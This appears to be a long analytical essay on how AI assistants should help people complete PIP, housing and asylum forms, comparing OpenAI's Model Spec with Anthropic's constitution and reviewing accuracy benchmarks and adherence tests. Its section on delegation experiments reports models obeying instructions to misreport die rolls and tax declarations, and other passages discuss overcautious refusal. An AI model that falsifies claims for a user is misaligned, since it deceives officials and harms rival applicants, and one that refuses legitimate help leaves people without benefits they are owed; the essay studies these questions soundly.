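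The new version groups its rules under five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Most of them favour helping the man with arthritis. He asked the assistant to look at his answer because he wants DWP to understand how well he can cook, so a model faithful to his intent would ask what he means by "I manage" rather than correct the punctuation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Explaining what "can" means on the form fits that description because it helps him understand the question and answer it himself.

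Minimising harm includes considering foreseeable consequences. He could be prosecuted if he makes a false claim, but he could also go without money he is owed if he describes a true claim badly. OpenAI also tells GPT not to turn a request for help into an unwanted lecture, so GPT should not open with a warning about benefit fraud when he has only asked about chopping vegetables.

### When a request looks suspicious

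The October 2025 version had more specific rules for doubtful requests. The model had to refuse once a user had stated an illicit intent, and otherwise assume good intentions. It could ask questions to improve its answer, but never merely to decide whether to refuse.

Under these rules, the woman in the shelter who asks what she should answer to get housed has not stated an illicit intent, so the model should assume that she wants to understand the questionnaire. If she adds that she doesn't care whether the answers are true, the model has a reason to refuse to give her false ones.

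The rule about questions fits eligibility assessments well. An assistant can ask the man how many days a week his daughter chops the vegetables, because it needs the number to write a good answer. His reply may also expose an exaggeration, because the assistant can check the draft against it. The assistant should not ask whether he is planning to lie, because that would insult honest claimants and catch few dishonest ones, who would just say no.

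In the insurance example, a user wanted to forge a doctor's signature on a claim. The model refused but offered lawful ways to get what the user needed. An invented burn on a PIP form is similar enough that the same answer applies. The assistant should not write it, but it can ask what actually happens when the man cooks and suggest evidence he could get from his doctor.

The example doesn't cover much more than that. Forgery and a made-up burn are plainly false, but a man who wonders whether having his daughter with him counts as supervision hasn't stated an illicit intent and may not have one.

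The new Spec probably keeps the substance of these rules, though the exact wording may well have changed. Mowshowitz, working from a comparison of the two texts, found the new Spec philosophically and practically similar to the old one. OpenAI replaced the "Stay in bounds" chapter, which held the rule on illicit behaviour, with one called "Minimize harm", but 日本時事新聞 does not list any loosening of that rule among the main changes.

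OpenAI expanded its guidance on inferring what users want. According to Mowshowitz, GPT should follow the intent of a request as well as its wording, and should check with the user if it expects that they might not endorse the request on reflection. A claimant who asks for "the worst version" of his condition may not know that he will sign a declaration, or that a contradiction could make the rest of his form less credible. GPT can tell him this, but it should not treat its prediction of what he would decide as his decision, so it shouldn't quietly write a milder version and present it as the one he asked for.

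### Legal advice and fairness

The October 2025 Spec told the model to give people information on legal matters without giving regulated advice, and to make its limits clear. Explaining the PIP regulations is clearly allowed under that rule. Telling a particular claimant that he will get four points is closer to advice, but DWP's booklet and the charities' guides already help claimants apply the regulations to themselves. Under the same Spec rule, the model would need to show more restraint with an asylum claim, because the law restricts who may advise on immigration.

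That version also had a rule on fairness, but it does little for the other people in the queue. It concerned equal treatment by the model, including when someone asks it to assess or choose between people, so it would apply directly if a housing office used GPT to rank Ana, Ben and Dev. If Grace asks GPT for help with her answers, the rule would require GPT to help her as readily as it helps anyone else, but it would not cover Dev, whom she may displace.

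OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which announced the February 2025 version, said the chapter on staying in bounds covered every reason its models should refuse a request. Harm to a competing applicant could therefore justify refusal only under a rule about something else, most obviously the one on illicit behaviour.

A rule based on illegality is clearer for PIP, where a knowing lie can lead to prosecution, than for housing, where the law on false answers may depend on the place and the programme. Yet a single lie harms other applicants least on the PIP form.

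### People outside the conversation

The October 2026 version partly fills this gap. 日本時事新聞 reports that, under the new value of care, GPT should consider people who appear in its work and those who use or rely on the results, and should follow the social and professional norms of the setting. A DWP official who reads a claim is relying on the result. Dev isn't using Grace's questionnaire, but it affects him, and Newsroom America summarises care as attending to the circumstances of "those affected".

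If GPT should follow the professional norms of welfare advisers, it has good reason to discourage exaggeration on a housing questionnaire, whether or not a false answer would be a crime.

Suppose a housing office prints "Complete this form without assistance" at the top of a form. Under the October 2025 rules, text that a user pastes into a conversation normally has no authority over the model, so GPT would not have to follow the sentence as an instruction, though it is still evidence of what the office expects. Under the newer rule on norms, GPT should at least point out the sentence and suggest that the applicant ask whether the office makes exceptions, since a disabled applicant may need one.

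Another rule covers side effects, meaning consequences of GPT's actions beyond what the user asked for. GPT needs explicit and specific permission before causing any that burden other people more than social norms accept. At first sight, this protects Dev from losing a flat because Grace made things up, but not from losing it because Ben told the truth.

But the permission comes from the user. The August version put the rule on side effects at the Root level, and OpenAI has since moved it to the User level, where users can explicitly override it. Grace might gladly permit something that would make Dev lose his home. The rule helps stop an agent from doing damage its user did not intend, but it is a poor safeguard against damage the user wants. Dev depends on the rules about illicit conduct and care for that protection.

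### What Anthropic asks of Claude

Anthropic relies less on specific rules than OpenAI does. Its constitution explains the values Anthropic wants Claude to have and mostly leaves Claude to weigh them. Anthropic acknowledges that rules are more predictable and make violations easier to spot, but it worries that they fail in cases their writers did not foresee. OpenAI defended its many default instructions in the 2025 version of its published rules, arguing that a model would be less predictable if it worked everything out from high-level principles on the fly.

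Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should basically never lie to or actively deceive anyone it interacts with. It should not tell white lies or mislead people with statements that are technically true or selectively framed. Anthropic does not make honesty an absolute rule, but wants it to work almost like one.

This standard covers only Claude's own sincere assertions. If the man asks whether having his daughter with him counts as supervision, Claude must give its honest view, even if he would prefer a different answer. If he asks Claude to draft his PIP answer about his arthritis in the first person, the standard doesn't cover the draft, because it is his statement.

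Anthropic treats whether Claude should help write false answers as a question of harm and Claude's wider values, not of Claude's own honesty. A novelist may need false answers for a character who cheats on a benefits form, and writing them deceives nobody. The decision depends on whether the answers will go to an official who will believe them.

To judge harm, Claude should consider how likely and severe it is, how many people it affects, whether they consented, and how much difference Claude's help makes. These considerations conflict in the case of the invented burn. Claude's help makes little difference because the man could write the sentence himself in a minute, and one false PIP award costs each taxpayer almost nothing, but the potential harm to him is more serious. If Grace invents seizures on a housing questionnaire, the harm falls on one identifiable household that has not agreed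 to it.

Judging by harm alone, Claude might refuse Grace more firmly than the man, but another standard in the constitution covers them both. Anthropic asks Claude to act as a highly ethical and effective professional would in its position, and one example it gives is not deceiving third parties on behalf of the person one is working for. This example fits eligibility assessments more directly than anything else in the constitution. It applies whether or not the lie is a crime, and it would also cover a true but misleading answer, such as one that leaves out the three days when the man cooks alone.

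### Whose side is Claude on?

Anthropic uses the term "principals" for those whose instructions Claude acts on, namely Anthropic itself, the businesses that build products on Claude (operators) and users. A DWP official and a rival applicant are not principals, though Claude should still care about their interests. The constitution gives the example of a negotiation, in which Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other side but not represent it.

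This supports truthful advocacy. Like a welfare adviser, Claude can help Ben make the best honest case for a flat without also pressing Dev's claim. It doesn't have to put every weak point first, but it should not help Ben win by deceiving the housing office. Anthropic also lists fairness among the values Claude should weigh, along with others such as people's welfare and the rule of law, but gives no formula for weighing them.

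The Spec probably allows advocacy too. GPT should approach questions objectively by default, but Newsroom America reports that users can explicitly ask it to take a particular perspective. A man who asks for the strongest case that the true facts of his situation support has made such a request.

Operators can narrow what Claude does, as the charity did with its PIP helper. Even then, Claude should by default tell users what it can't help with, so they can look elsewhere. Someone with a week left to challenge a refusal would lose time if the helper kept changing the subject.

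If Claude declines part of a task, it should say so rather than secretly do that part badly. Suppose the man asks Claude to write "every day" after telling it that the true figure is four days a week. If Claude writes "four days" instead, it should tell him that it kept the true figure and explain why.

### Everyone who might send the message

Anthropic repeatedly warns against excessive caution, including on legal questions. It says unhelpful answers have real downsides, and counts needless caveats, moralising and assuming bad intent on thin evidence as failures. Since Claude usually cannot check who a user is, Anthropic suggests that it imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choose the best response for all of them. Claude should refuse some requests even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer, because the possible harm is so severe, but help with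 others even if most senders mean badly, because the possible harm is small.

The exercise shows that a suspicious phrase may be weak evidence of dishonesty. In an invented example, 1,000 people want help with an assessment and 100 of them are willing to lie. Sixty of those 100 ask bluntly which answer scores highest. So do 90 of the 900 honest people, who are anxious or do not know how else to ask. Of the 150 people who ask, 60% are honest. If only 20 of the 1,000 were willing to lie and the same proportions asked, 98 honest people and 12 dishonest ones would send the message.

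There is no good estimate of how many of the people asking are honest, for either PIP or the VI-SPDAT. But the assistant's reply need not depend heavily on that number, because explaining the criteria and asking about the applicant's life suit honest people and give little help to dishonest ones.

A request to describe seizures the applicant has never had is different, because nearly everyone who sends it with a benefits form wants to deceive someone. Refusing therefore does almost no harm to honest people. Claude can still offer to help with any health problems the applicant does have.

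### The same cooking question under both sets of rules

Applied to the man's PIP form, the two documents lead to similar results:

| Kind of help | Model Spec | Claude's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Explain what "can" means | Yes, it helps him understand and act | Yes, and refusing would be overcautious |
| Ask about facts he forgot | Yes, keeping his words apart from GPT's guesses | Yes, without steering him towards a false account |
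| Put true facts clearly | Yes | Yes, but not so as to mislead DWP |
| Explain the points | Probably yes, since the scale is public law | Probably yes, for the same reason |
| Turn "four days" into "every day" | No, once he has said that it is four | No, it would deceive DWP for him |
| Invent a burn | No, but offer lawful help | No, but offer help with the true facts |

Only the answer about inventing a burn has a close precedent in either document, the forged signature. The other answers are inferences, and the one about points is the least certain. Both developers want their models to share useful information freely, and anyone can look up the PIP scale. Neither document distinguishes a published legal test from a housing questionnaire with secret weights. A developer that wanted its assistant to treat the two differently would have to derive the distinction from the general rules on harm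 or add a rule.

The documents also leave open the hardest part of score-led advice. If the man decides after seeing the scale that his daughter has been supervising him all along, both documents give the assistant reasons to ask what she does in the kitchen. They don't determine what the assistant should write if his answer is vague.

### Usage policies

Developers also publish usage policies, which set out what customers may do with a product and are shorter and blunter than the rules for models. OpenAI's policies, as revised in October 2025, forbid using its services for fraud and scams. Google's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI also bans fraud and other deceptive acts. A claimant who gets an assistant to invent a symptom has probably broken such a policy, even if the assistant didn't object.

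The bans on fraud add little to the rules for models, because they don't specify when a generous description becomes a false one. Rules on professional advice could affect honest applicants more. OpenAI's policies also forbid tailored advice that requires a licence, such as legal advice, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. This rule probably doesn't cover PIP advice in England, which needs no licence, but it may cover advice on a British asylum claim. A strict reading could prevent assistants from helping asylum applicants who cannot find a solicitor, though explaining the official process is arguably information rather than advice.

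Anthropic's 2025 usage policy puts extra conditions on businesses that offer legal guidance to the public through Claude. A qualified professional has to review the guidance before it is final, and the business has to disclose that it uses AI. A charity's PIP helper might therefore need a human adviser to check its drafts, while nobody would check the drafts of a claimant who uses Claude on his own. The review makes the charity's service safer but also slower and more expensive, which could push some claimants towards using the chatbot alone.

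However, OpenAI presents wide access as one of its main aims, and its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) favours AI that more people can use over AI whose benefits go to a few. If OpenAI holds to that aim, it should be reluctant to let a rule about licences stop people with no adviser from learning what a form means.

### Obvious examples

Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, argues that in many of the new Spec's new examples, several considerations all lead to the same answer. A model or a reader can't learn from such examples what to do when the considerations conflict. This criticism applies to eligibility assessments.

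The reported examples support his view. In one, a user who once asked GPT to stop her from ordering sweets on impulse now asks for a lava cake. GPT should ask whether she means to make an exception, rather than refuse or order it without comment. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) describes another, in which a woman has told GPT that she is pregnant, and GPT must not reveal this in a draft to her colleagues. Few people would disagree with either answer.

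A better test case would involve an applicant with a real need, a true answer that may mislead, and an unseen competitor. Suitable examples include the woman who sometimes misses appointments and could honestly answer yes or no to the question about memory, and Ella, whose accurate answers put her ahead of Carla only because Carla had no help. If OpenAI published its answers to cases like these, readers could see how it ranks the user's interests against other people's, and critics could dispute specific decisions.

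The forged signature example has the same weakness, since forgery is illegal, dishonest and risky for the user. Easy examples are still useful because they can stop a model from refusing every request that mentions a claim, and the offer of lawful help is worth teaching even when the refusal is obvious.

Mowshowitz also contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character, and thinks the latest revision has widened the difference. The difference matters less for these forms than it might seem, because the two approaches agree on cases at either extreme. For cases in between, OpenAI's rules are easier for an outsider to check, while Anthropic's standard against deceiving third parties covers more misleading answers that are not clearly illegal. Claude's judgement is harder to predict, and a claimant might reasonably want to know before starting whether the assistant will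 help him finish.

### When the assistant submits the form

So far the applicant has signed and sent the form himself. But AI agents can now fill in web pages, send emails and take other actions for their users. An agent that submits the form may be making statements of its own as well as helping with the user's.

If the man writes his own answers and tells an agent to upload them, the agent is acting much like a courier, and the claims about his hands are still his. But if a housing office emails him to ask how many times he went to hospital, and the agent replies in its own name that he went four times, the agent is making that claim itself. If Claude were that agent and had reason to believe he went twice, its near-absolute rule on its own honesty would apply, because it would be deceiving someone it was interacting with.

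An agent that answers an assessor's questions by phone or in a live chat is in the same position. If it tried to avoid this by speaking as "I" in the applicant's name, the assessor would wrongly believe she was talking to him, even if every answer was correct. The agent should therefore identify itself and make clear which facts come from the applicant.

The declaration on a PIP form raises a further problem because it covers what the claimant knows, which an agent has no way to verify. If the agent ticks the declaration box before the claimant has read the answers, the declaration may be false even if every answer is true.

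Under the Spec's rules on context, GPT should distinguish what a user has said from what it has inferred, and should not use information just because it is available. An agent with a long memory might recall that the man mentioned sore hands in March and fill in "daily pain" for him. It should either leave that field blank or mark the entry as its own guess and ask him. It should be equally careful with old information that hurts his claim. A fishing trip he mentioned last spring may be weak evidence of his grip now, so the agent should ask him about it if it matters and not send it to DWP on its own initiative.

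Under the Spec, GPT should also state its assumptions or ask before an action that is unclear, sensitive or costly. KIberblick gives the Spec's example of an agent that pays bills automatically but checks with the user if a payee's bank details have changed. Submitting a benefits claim seems at least as sensitive, because the user may not be able to retract it and a mistake could cost them months of income or lead to an accusation of fraud.

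OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe the principles for agents that OpenAI added in September 2025. An agent should act within a scope agreed with the user, like a consultant under contract, and should minimise and disclose irreversible actions. A user who says "Help me with my PIP form" has not given the agent permission to submit it. Even "submit it when it's ready" leaves open who decides when it is ready, so the agent should show the user the final answers and wait for confirmation before submitting them.

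According to Mowshowitz, the new Spec also tells GPT not to get around a prohibition by delegating or acting indirectly. If GPT refuses to write a false answer, it should not pass the task to another agent that will. It should also treat the side effects of its actions as real unless someone explicitly says they aren't, even if the task looks like a test. Otherwise, an agent that mistook an unfamiliar government website for a practice page might send a careless claim to a real official.

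An agent may discover a mistake after submitting the form. If the man now mentions that his daughter helps three days a week, not four, the agent should tell him that the answer needs correcting and offer to do it. If he refuses, Claude can decline to repeat the old figure or to continue with the claim. Under its constitution, Claude should basically rule out unauthorised whistleblowing for now, so Anthropic doesn't expect it to report him to DWP. A lawyer has a stronger duty to correct false evidence before a court, but reporting the man would be a drastic step for an agent that might have misunderstood him.

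## What do AI assistants do when people ask?

Claimants already use chatbots to fill in benefit forms. In *ChatGPT*, a thread on the Benefits and Work forum, Ianeif2 describes working through the PIP form with one. On earlier forms, Ianeif2 had written far too much out of anxiety, repeating the same facts in answer after answer. ChatGPT explained what each question meant, so the new answers were more relevant and easier to read. Ianeif2 advises others to tell it about their own difficulties, with real examples, before letting it word anything.

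Most of this is explaining questions and stating true facts clearly. But after every answer, ChatGPT told Ianeif2 why these problems were consistent with what an assessor would expect in someone of that age with that illness, which is closer to score-led advice. This could reassure an honest claimant, but someone whose illness takes an unusual course might leave out true details that don't fit what assessors expect.

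Other users report mixed results. In M&E's *ChatGPT*, another thread on the same forum, a member who completes PIP forms with clients found the tool very useful in some respects but said some of its advice was wrong. *Using AI for benefit advice*, a post on the disability charity Scope's forum, warns that answers about Universal Credit may be out of date or apply to another part of the UK. These are anecdotes from people who chose to post. A Benefits and Work moderator told Ianeif2 that some claimants are undoubtedly using ChatGPT for the form, but that it is impossible to say how many.

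Some AI tools are made specifically to help with benefits forms. Disability Horizons' *Personal Independence Payment (PIP) Applications* describes the PIP Form Writer GPT, which runs inside ChatGPT. Its creator, Duncan Edwards, spent seven years helping people with benefits applications. The claimant pastes in a question from the form and describes how the activity affects them. The tool can ask further questions, then arranges the account in plain English for the claimant to edit. The company recommends showing the draft to an adviser.

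Disability Horizons says that the tool cannot invent or exaggerate. It is good to instruct a chatbot not to do either, but language models don't always follow instructions and the company cites no tests, so this is a risky promise. The company does acknowledge that the tool won't know if a claimant tells it something untrue.

The best survey figures cover legal problems generally. *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs*, by the legal charity JUSTICE, describes a survey of 3,287 people in the UK that the charity ran with the Administrative Fairness Lab in December 2025 and January 2026. Of the 1,428 who reported a legal dispute in the past two years, 233 (16.3%) had used a chatbot for help with it. The share was 26% among people aged 18 to 24 and 10% among those aged 55 to 64.

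Seventy-seven of the users shared their conversations. Many had asked the chatbot to improve a draft or write a letter, and some wanted reassurance as much as information. Only 6% of chatbot users had relied on AI alone. Chatbot users were less likely than other people with disputes to have consulted a solicitor, but somewhat more likely to have gone to Citizens Advice or a legal helpline. Advisers may therefore see many of these drafts before an official does. JUSTICE's *One in six people with a legal problem turning to AI* (2026) mentions anecdotal reports that advice services are struggling with the volume of AI-generated documents.

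The survey doesn't show how many people use chatbots for a first benefits claim. Its participants came from an online panel, so it also missed the people least likely to use an assistant.

### How accurate is the advice?

The most recent test, Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026), covers SNAP, the US food benefit. Policy experts validated 459 questions that clients might ask, with about seven marking criteria for each. The published scores use 230 of the questions. One model plays the client and answers any follow-up questions from the assistant, and another marks the assistant's advice against the criteria.

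By 12 October 2026, Vals AI had tested 50 models. Claude Opus 5 came first, meeting 76.9% of the criteria. Gemini 4 Argon met 69.8%, GPT-6 Sol 56.6% and the lowest-scoring model 41.4%. GPT-6 Sol scored lower than the older GPT 5.5.

A score of 77% includes credit for partly complete answers, so it is not the share of answers that were right. A model that met five of seven criteria on every question would score 71% without giving one complete answer. Vals AI found that the marking model agreed with human experts on 80.6% of judgments. When they disagreed, the model more often failed something the experts had passed than the reverse, so the true scores may be somewhat higher, but still hardly high enough for someone whose food money depends on the answer.

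Vals AI also tested a smaller group of models with and without web search, and with and without a chance to ask the client questions. The company has published two versions of the results:

| What the assistant could do | Average score, first version | Average score, revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Give one answer, no search | 42.9% | 28.2% |
| Give one answer, with search | 49.5% | 32.7% |
| Hold a conversation, no search | 50.0% | 52.7% |
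| Hold a conversation, with search | 56.3% | 58.4% |

Conversation helped by about seven points in one version of the test and nearly 25 in the other, so the size of the benefit depends heavily on how the test works. Since it helped in both, there is some support for an assistant asking the man with arthritis what he means by "I manage" before rewriting his answer.

The experts found that models often made errors when an answer depended on a local office's procedures, when the rules had changed recently, and when several rules applied at once. All three problems matter for the woman in the shelter, whose community may have its own cut-off, version of the VI-SPDAT and rules about drinking. SNAP questions mostly have answers that an expert can check, but deciding whether the daughter's presence in the kitchen counts as supervision takes more judgment, so accuracy on SNAP questions doesn't show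 how well a model would make that judgment.

### British rules and British errors

Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026), in *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, tested 11 models on questions about UK government services, including benefits, housing and immigration. A language model wrote 22,066 questions and reference answers from pages on gov.uk, the government's website, and the researchers used part of this set for the test. They broke each reference answer into separate facts and each model's answer into separate claims, then calculated a score:

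F = 2PR / (P + R)

P is the share of the model's claims that the reference answer supports. R is the number of supported claims divided by the number of facts in the reference answer, capped at 1. Suppose the reference answer contains four facts and supports four of a model's eight claims. P is then 0.5, R is 1 and the score is 0.67. The other four claims may be false, or true but missing from the reference answer, so the score is not an error rate.

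Without examples to imitate, the models averaged between 0.75 and 0.87, with Claude 4.5 Haiku highest, but individual scores varied widely. ChatGPT 5.2 had a median of 0.96 but a mean of 0.81, so most of its answers were very good and a minority were very poor. A claimant sees only one answer and can't tell which kind it is. The models declined to answer at most 1.4% of the time, so claimants seldom got a warning that way.

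The Open Data Institute, which led the research, gives examples of the mistakes. GPT-OSS-20B wrongly told someone caring for an orphaned child that they couldn't get Guardian's Allowance if they received other benefits for the child. Qwen3-32B told a pregnant woman that she could get the Sure Start Maternity Grant in Scotland, where it isn't available. Mistakes like these could lead people to give up valid claims or waste time on hopeless ones.

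An assistant that uses only official guidance may do better. The UK government's chatbot, GOV.UK Chat, runs on Claude and draws its answers from GOV.UK. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that the chatbot's accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest tests to 90%. Assessors count an answer as inaccurate if it doesn't meet the standards for published guidance, often because it covers only part of the question.

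Outside testers found more problems. *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026), by the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), describes the group's small test, which used only tax questions and suggested accuracy below 90%. One tester wrote that their pension was £33,000 and asked whether they had to give back their heating payment. The chatbot said no. The answer depends on whether their total income is above £35,000, and the chatbot had not asked about other income. It did suggest checking, but someone who read only the first line would have missed this.

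The same thing could happen with a PIP form. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) argues that when people without lawyers describe their problems to a model, the most worrying and probably most likely outcome is that it accepts a mistaken premise and builds on it. If the man says he can cook, an assistant may write a fluent paragraph about how well he manages.

One remedy is to limit what the model decides. In *PeerCoPilot* (2025), a tool for American mental health organisations, GPT-4 picks out facts such as age, income and savings, and the tool then uses fixed formulas to assess whether the person qualifies for a benefit. The designers didn't trust GPT-4 to judge eligibility, because its information could be wrong or out of date. This method works for income limits, but there is no formula for judging whether someone can chop vegetables to an acceptable standard.

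The evidence on immigration is thinner. Vals AI says its questions underrepresent the subject. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) compares eight models with a formal rule engine on eligibility rules, including parts of the test for British citizenship, and reports a pattern of failures where one exception leads to another. In *ImmigrationQA* (2026), a collection of questions on US immigration law, 47.6% of the training examples are time-sensitive, so a policy change could make their answers wrong. These tests all concern rules and don't measure how often an assistant adds details, such as a broken door or a third officer, to an asylum applicant's statement. Those additions could do more damage than a wrong filing fee.

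### Will an assistant cheat for its user?

An assistant that knows the rules perfectly could still use them to help someone lie. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) studied whether people ask machines to cheat for them and whether the machines comply.

In the first experiment, 597 people saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point they reported. Honest reports would have earned them 35 cents, and reporting a six every time would have earned 60. Some participants reported the rolls themselves. The others delegated the reports to a simple program in one of three ways. They could set a rule for each roll, such as "if it shows 2, report 2". They could choose a dataset of honest or dishonest reports for the program to learn from. Or they could turn a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

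| How participants made their reports | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Set explicit rules | about 75% |
| Chose an example dataset | about 50% |
| Set a goal on the dial | about 15% |

A second experiment let people choose whether to delegate, and those who did behaved in much the same way. Köbis and colleagues think that vague instructions make cheating easier because people can get a dishonest result without telling the machine to lie, or having to think of themselves as liars. (The honest share for the dial includes only people who set it to full accuracy. Anyone who set it even one notch away counted as cheating.)

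"What should I answer to get housed?" is a goal of this kind. The woman who types it may never picture herself giving a false answer, and may not want to give one. But when participants in a later experiment wrote instructions in their own words, as people do in a chat box, instead of setting a dial, only about a quarter said they had asked for any cheating. They also did not clearly ask for more cheating from a machine than from a person. I would therefore worry more about a form-writing tool with a button marked "maximise my award" than about a blank chat box, if people treat the button as they treated the dial.

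In the later experiments, Köbis and colleagues also tested whether people and language models would follow the written instructions. The people were paid extra if they did. When the instructions called for full cheating on the die rolls, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time and Llama 3.3 complied 79% of the time. Many of the people reported honestly instead, although it cost them money.

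The researchers repeated the test with taxes. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and had to declare their earnings, and 35% of what they declared went to the Red Cross. Models followed about 60% of the instructions to declare nothing. Across the two tasks, human agents followed roughly 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully. The tax task is the better guide to benefit claims because it involves a declaration, and somebody else loses money if the declaration is false. The models may have complied less often in this task because they recognised tax evasion as wrong, and they might well recognise benefit fraud too.

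Köbis and colleagues also tested three warnings. One was a general reminder that dishonesty is wrong, another said that misreporting in this task was dishonest, and the third prohibited misreporting in it. They put each warning either in the system instructions, which a business writes for a model, or at the end of the user's message. Warnings generally reduced cheating but usually did not eliminate it. The prohibition worked best in both tasks when it came at the end of the user's message. In the die-roll task, GPT-4 responded well to every warning, but the three newer models mostly kept cheating unless the user's message ended with the prohibition.

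These experiments show that a model can be much more obedient than a person when someone asks it to cheat, and that a general appeal to honesty may not be enough to stop it. But all four models are several generations old, so the results should not be read as rates for the assistants people use now. The human agents were also members of the public rather than welfare advisers, who could lose their jobs for cheating. In the experiments, the model knew what the die showed and had to report something else, which is like writing "every day" after the man has said four days a week, but in score-led advice the assistant may not know whether the answer is false.

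### Do models follow their developers' rules?

Developers' rules against deception would help if models reliably followed them. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 16 models from six developers followed 118 statements from the rules published by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. GPT-4.1 wrote 20 prompts to test each statement, 2,360 in all, and other models judged whether each response complied.

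The main measure was how often a model followed its developer's rules, as judged by another copy of the same model. This test is lenient, because a model might be expected to approve of its own behaviour. Claude 3.7 Sonnet complied 84% of the time, GPT-4.1 74% (79% in the paper's introduction) and Gemini 2.0 Flash 64%. GPT-4.1 did worse on some rules, including the one on regulated advice, which matters for asylum claims.

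The researchers chose prompts that would produce both compliant and non-compliant answers, so these percentages don't show how often assistants fail in everyday use. The judges also made mistakes. Under an OpenAI rule that allowed only generic advice in an emergency, they marked models down for explaining how to perform CPR, even though it could save a life. A judge that read a rule on legal advice as literally might penalise an assistant for explaining the PIP points, which any claimant can look up.

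OpenAI has since published its own tests in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026), using 596 prompts to cover 225 points in the Model Spec. Each prompt had a short note on what counts as compliance. GPT-4o complied 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. The improvement is encouraging, but GPT-5 Thinking marked the answers, and Ahmed and colleagues found that some models slightly favour their own. OpenAI has revised the Spec since these tests.

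Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the overall scores too seriously, because the scores don't weight rules by importance or by how often they matter. The prompts are simple, everyday ones that aren't designed to trick the model, and there are fewer than three for each point. A model could score 87% and still write "every day" for every claimant who asked, or refuse them all.

Outsiders often can't fill this gap from what developers publish. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* points out that it can be unclear whether a rule has any matching test. Its example is the report on GPT-5.3 Codex, a coding model. The report discusses avoiding actions that destroy data but doesn't clearly include a test of whether the model stops to ask for approval when it should. An agent needs to ask for that kind of approval before it submits a benefits claim.

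### A test of the actual request

None of these studies gave a model an eligibility form and a set of true facts, then asked it to improve the applicant's chances. Such a study would not be especially difficult to run.

Researchers could begin with 60 invented applicants, 20 each for PIP, a housing questionnaire and an asylum claim. Experienced advisers would write a sheet of facts for each applicant, then a second version with one important fact changed. For example, the man with arthritis has a daughter who chops his vegetables four days a week in one version and one day a week in the other. Both versions of him would send the same opening message. If an assistant writes equally strong answers for both, it is ignoring the changed fact. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) uses similar pairs for 50 American benefits, with one person in each pair who qualifies and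 one who doesn't.

Each applicant would ask for the six kinds of help in separate conversations: explaining a question, recalling facts, wording them, using the scoring, exaggerating and inventing. For the last two, the applicant would state the truth before asking for something else. As in Vals AI's test, another model would play the applicant, but it would reveal most facts only if the assistant asked. The researchers could then see whether the assistant found out about the daughter.

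This makes 720 conversations for each model. If they were independent, that would be about enough to distinguish a model that adds false facts in 10% of its conversations from one that does so in 15%. But conversations about the same applicant will tend to resemble each other, so adding applicants would be better than repeating the same ones. The study should include Claude, GPT, Gemini and at least one open-weight model, which anyone can download and build into a form-writing tool.

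Specialists who did not know which model they were marking would count the relevant true facts in each draft, the false ones, and any mistakes about the rules. They would also record refusals and decide what award the draft would probably earn. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the results for 100 applicants who qualify and 100 who don't look like this:

| Assistant | Qualifying applicants who get an award | Other applicants who get an award |
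|---|---|---|
| Refuses to help | 50 | 5 |
| Inflates every answer | 95 | 60 |
| Asks for the facts and keeps to them | 80 | 5 |

The assistant that inflates every answer would score best in a study that counted only successful claims. Refusing would score as well as careful help if the study counted only wrong awards, even though refusing leaves 30 more people without money they are owed.

The researchers could then vary the conditions. Some applicants would ask outright for a false answer, while others would say only that they needed to win. Some would use an ordinary chatbot, others a charity's assistant specifically instructed not to change facts, and others an agent that submits a form to a mock website. Welfare advisers should answer a sample of the same requests, to show whether a model that overstates one answer in 20 does so more often than they do.

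The woman in the shelter might be too tired or ashamed to tell the assistant about her drinking, whereas a simulated applicant will report drinking as soon as the assistant asks. A second stage would therefore need real applicants, with an adviser checking each draft against a longer interview with the applicant before anyone submits it.

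## How should an assistant answer, from easy requests to hard ones?

Until somebody runs such a trial, developers have to choose how their assistants behave without knowing how many applicants each choice would help or harm. An assistant could decline and refer the applicant to a human adviser, give only general information, practise truthful advocacy, or act as a full advocate and write whatever gives the applicant the best chance of the result they want.

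### Four policies

A developer might reasonably want an assistant to refer applicants to a human adviser, because an adviser can check things that the assistant can't see and models still make many mistakes about benefits. But a referral helps only if the applicant gets an appointment. Someone with a week left to challenge a refusal may not get one in time, and someone who was ashamed to ask for help the first time may not ask again.

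An assistant that gives only general information can help everyone at once. Experts can check its explanations in advance, and it never alters anybody's evidence, which is a major advantage in asylum claims. But it leaves applicants to apply the rules to themselves. The man who wrote "I manage" could read a perfect explanation of "can" and still not connect it with his daughter and the vegetables.

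In truthful advocacy, the assistant makes that connection for him. It asks about his life, compares what he says with the criteria and drafts the strongest answer the facts support. This takes longer, relies on his word, and carries some risk that a leading question will make an honest person believe something false.

The argument for full advocacy is that the applicant, not the assistant, has to live with the result. The institution has staff to check the answers, while the applicant may have nobody to help. On this view, the person who signs the form decides whether to tell the truth.

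The table shows how each policy would handle eight requests.

| Request | Referral | General information | Truthful advocacy | Full advocacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does asthma count as a lung problem? | Suggests an adviser | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "I wash fine", from a woman whose sister helps her out of the bath | Suggests an adviser | Explains the question | Asks about the days without her sister | Writes that she can never wash |
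| A condition with good and bad weeks | Suggests an adviser | Says to describe both | Helps him count them | Describes the bad weeks |
| What answer scores highest? | Suggests an adviser | Explains the criteria | Asks for the facts first | Gives the answer |
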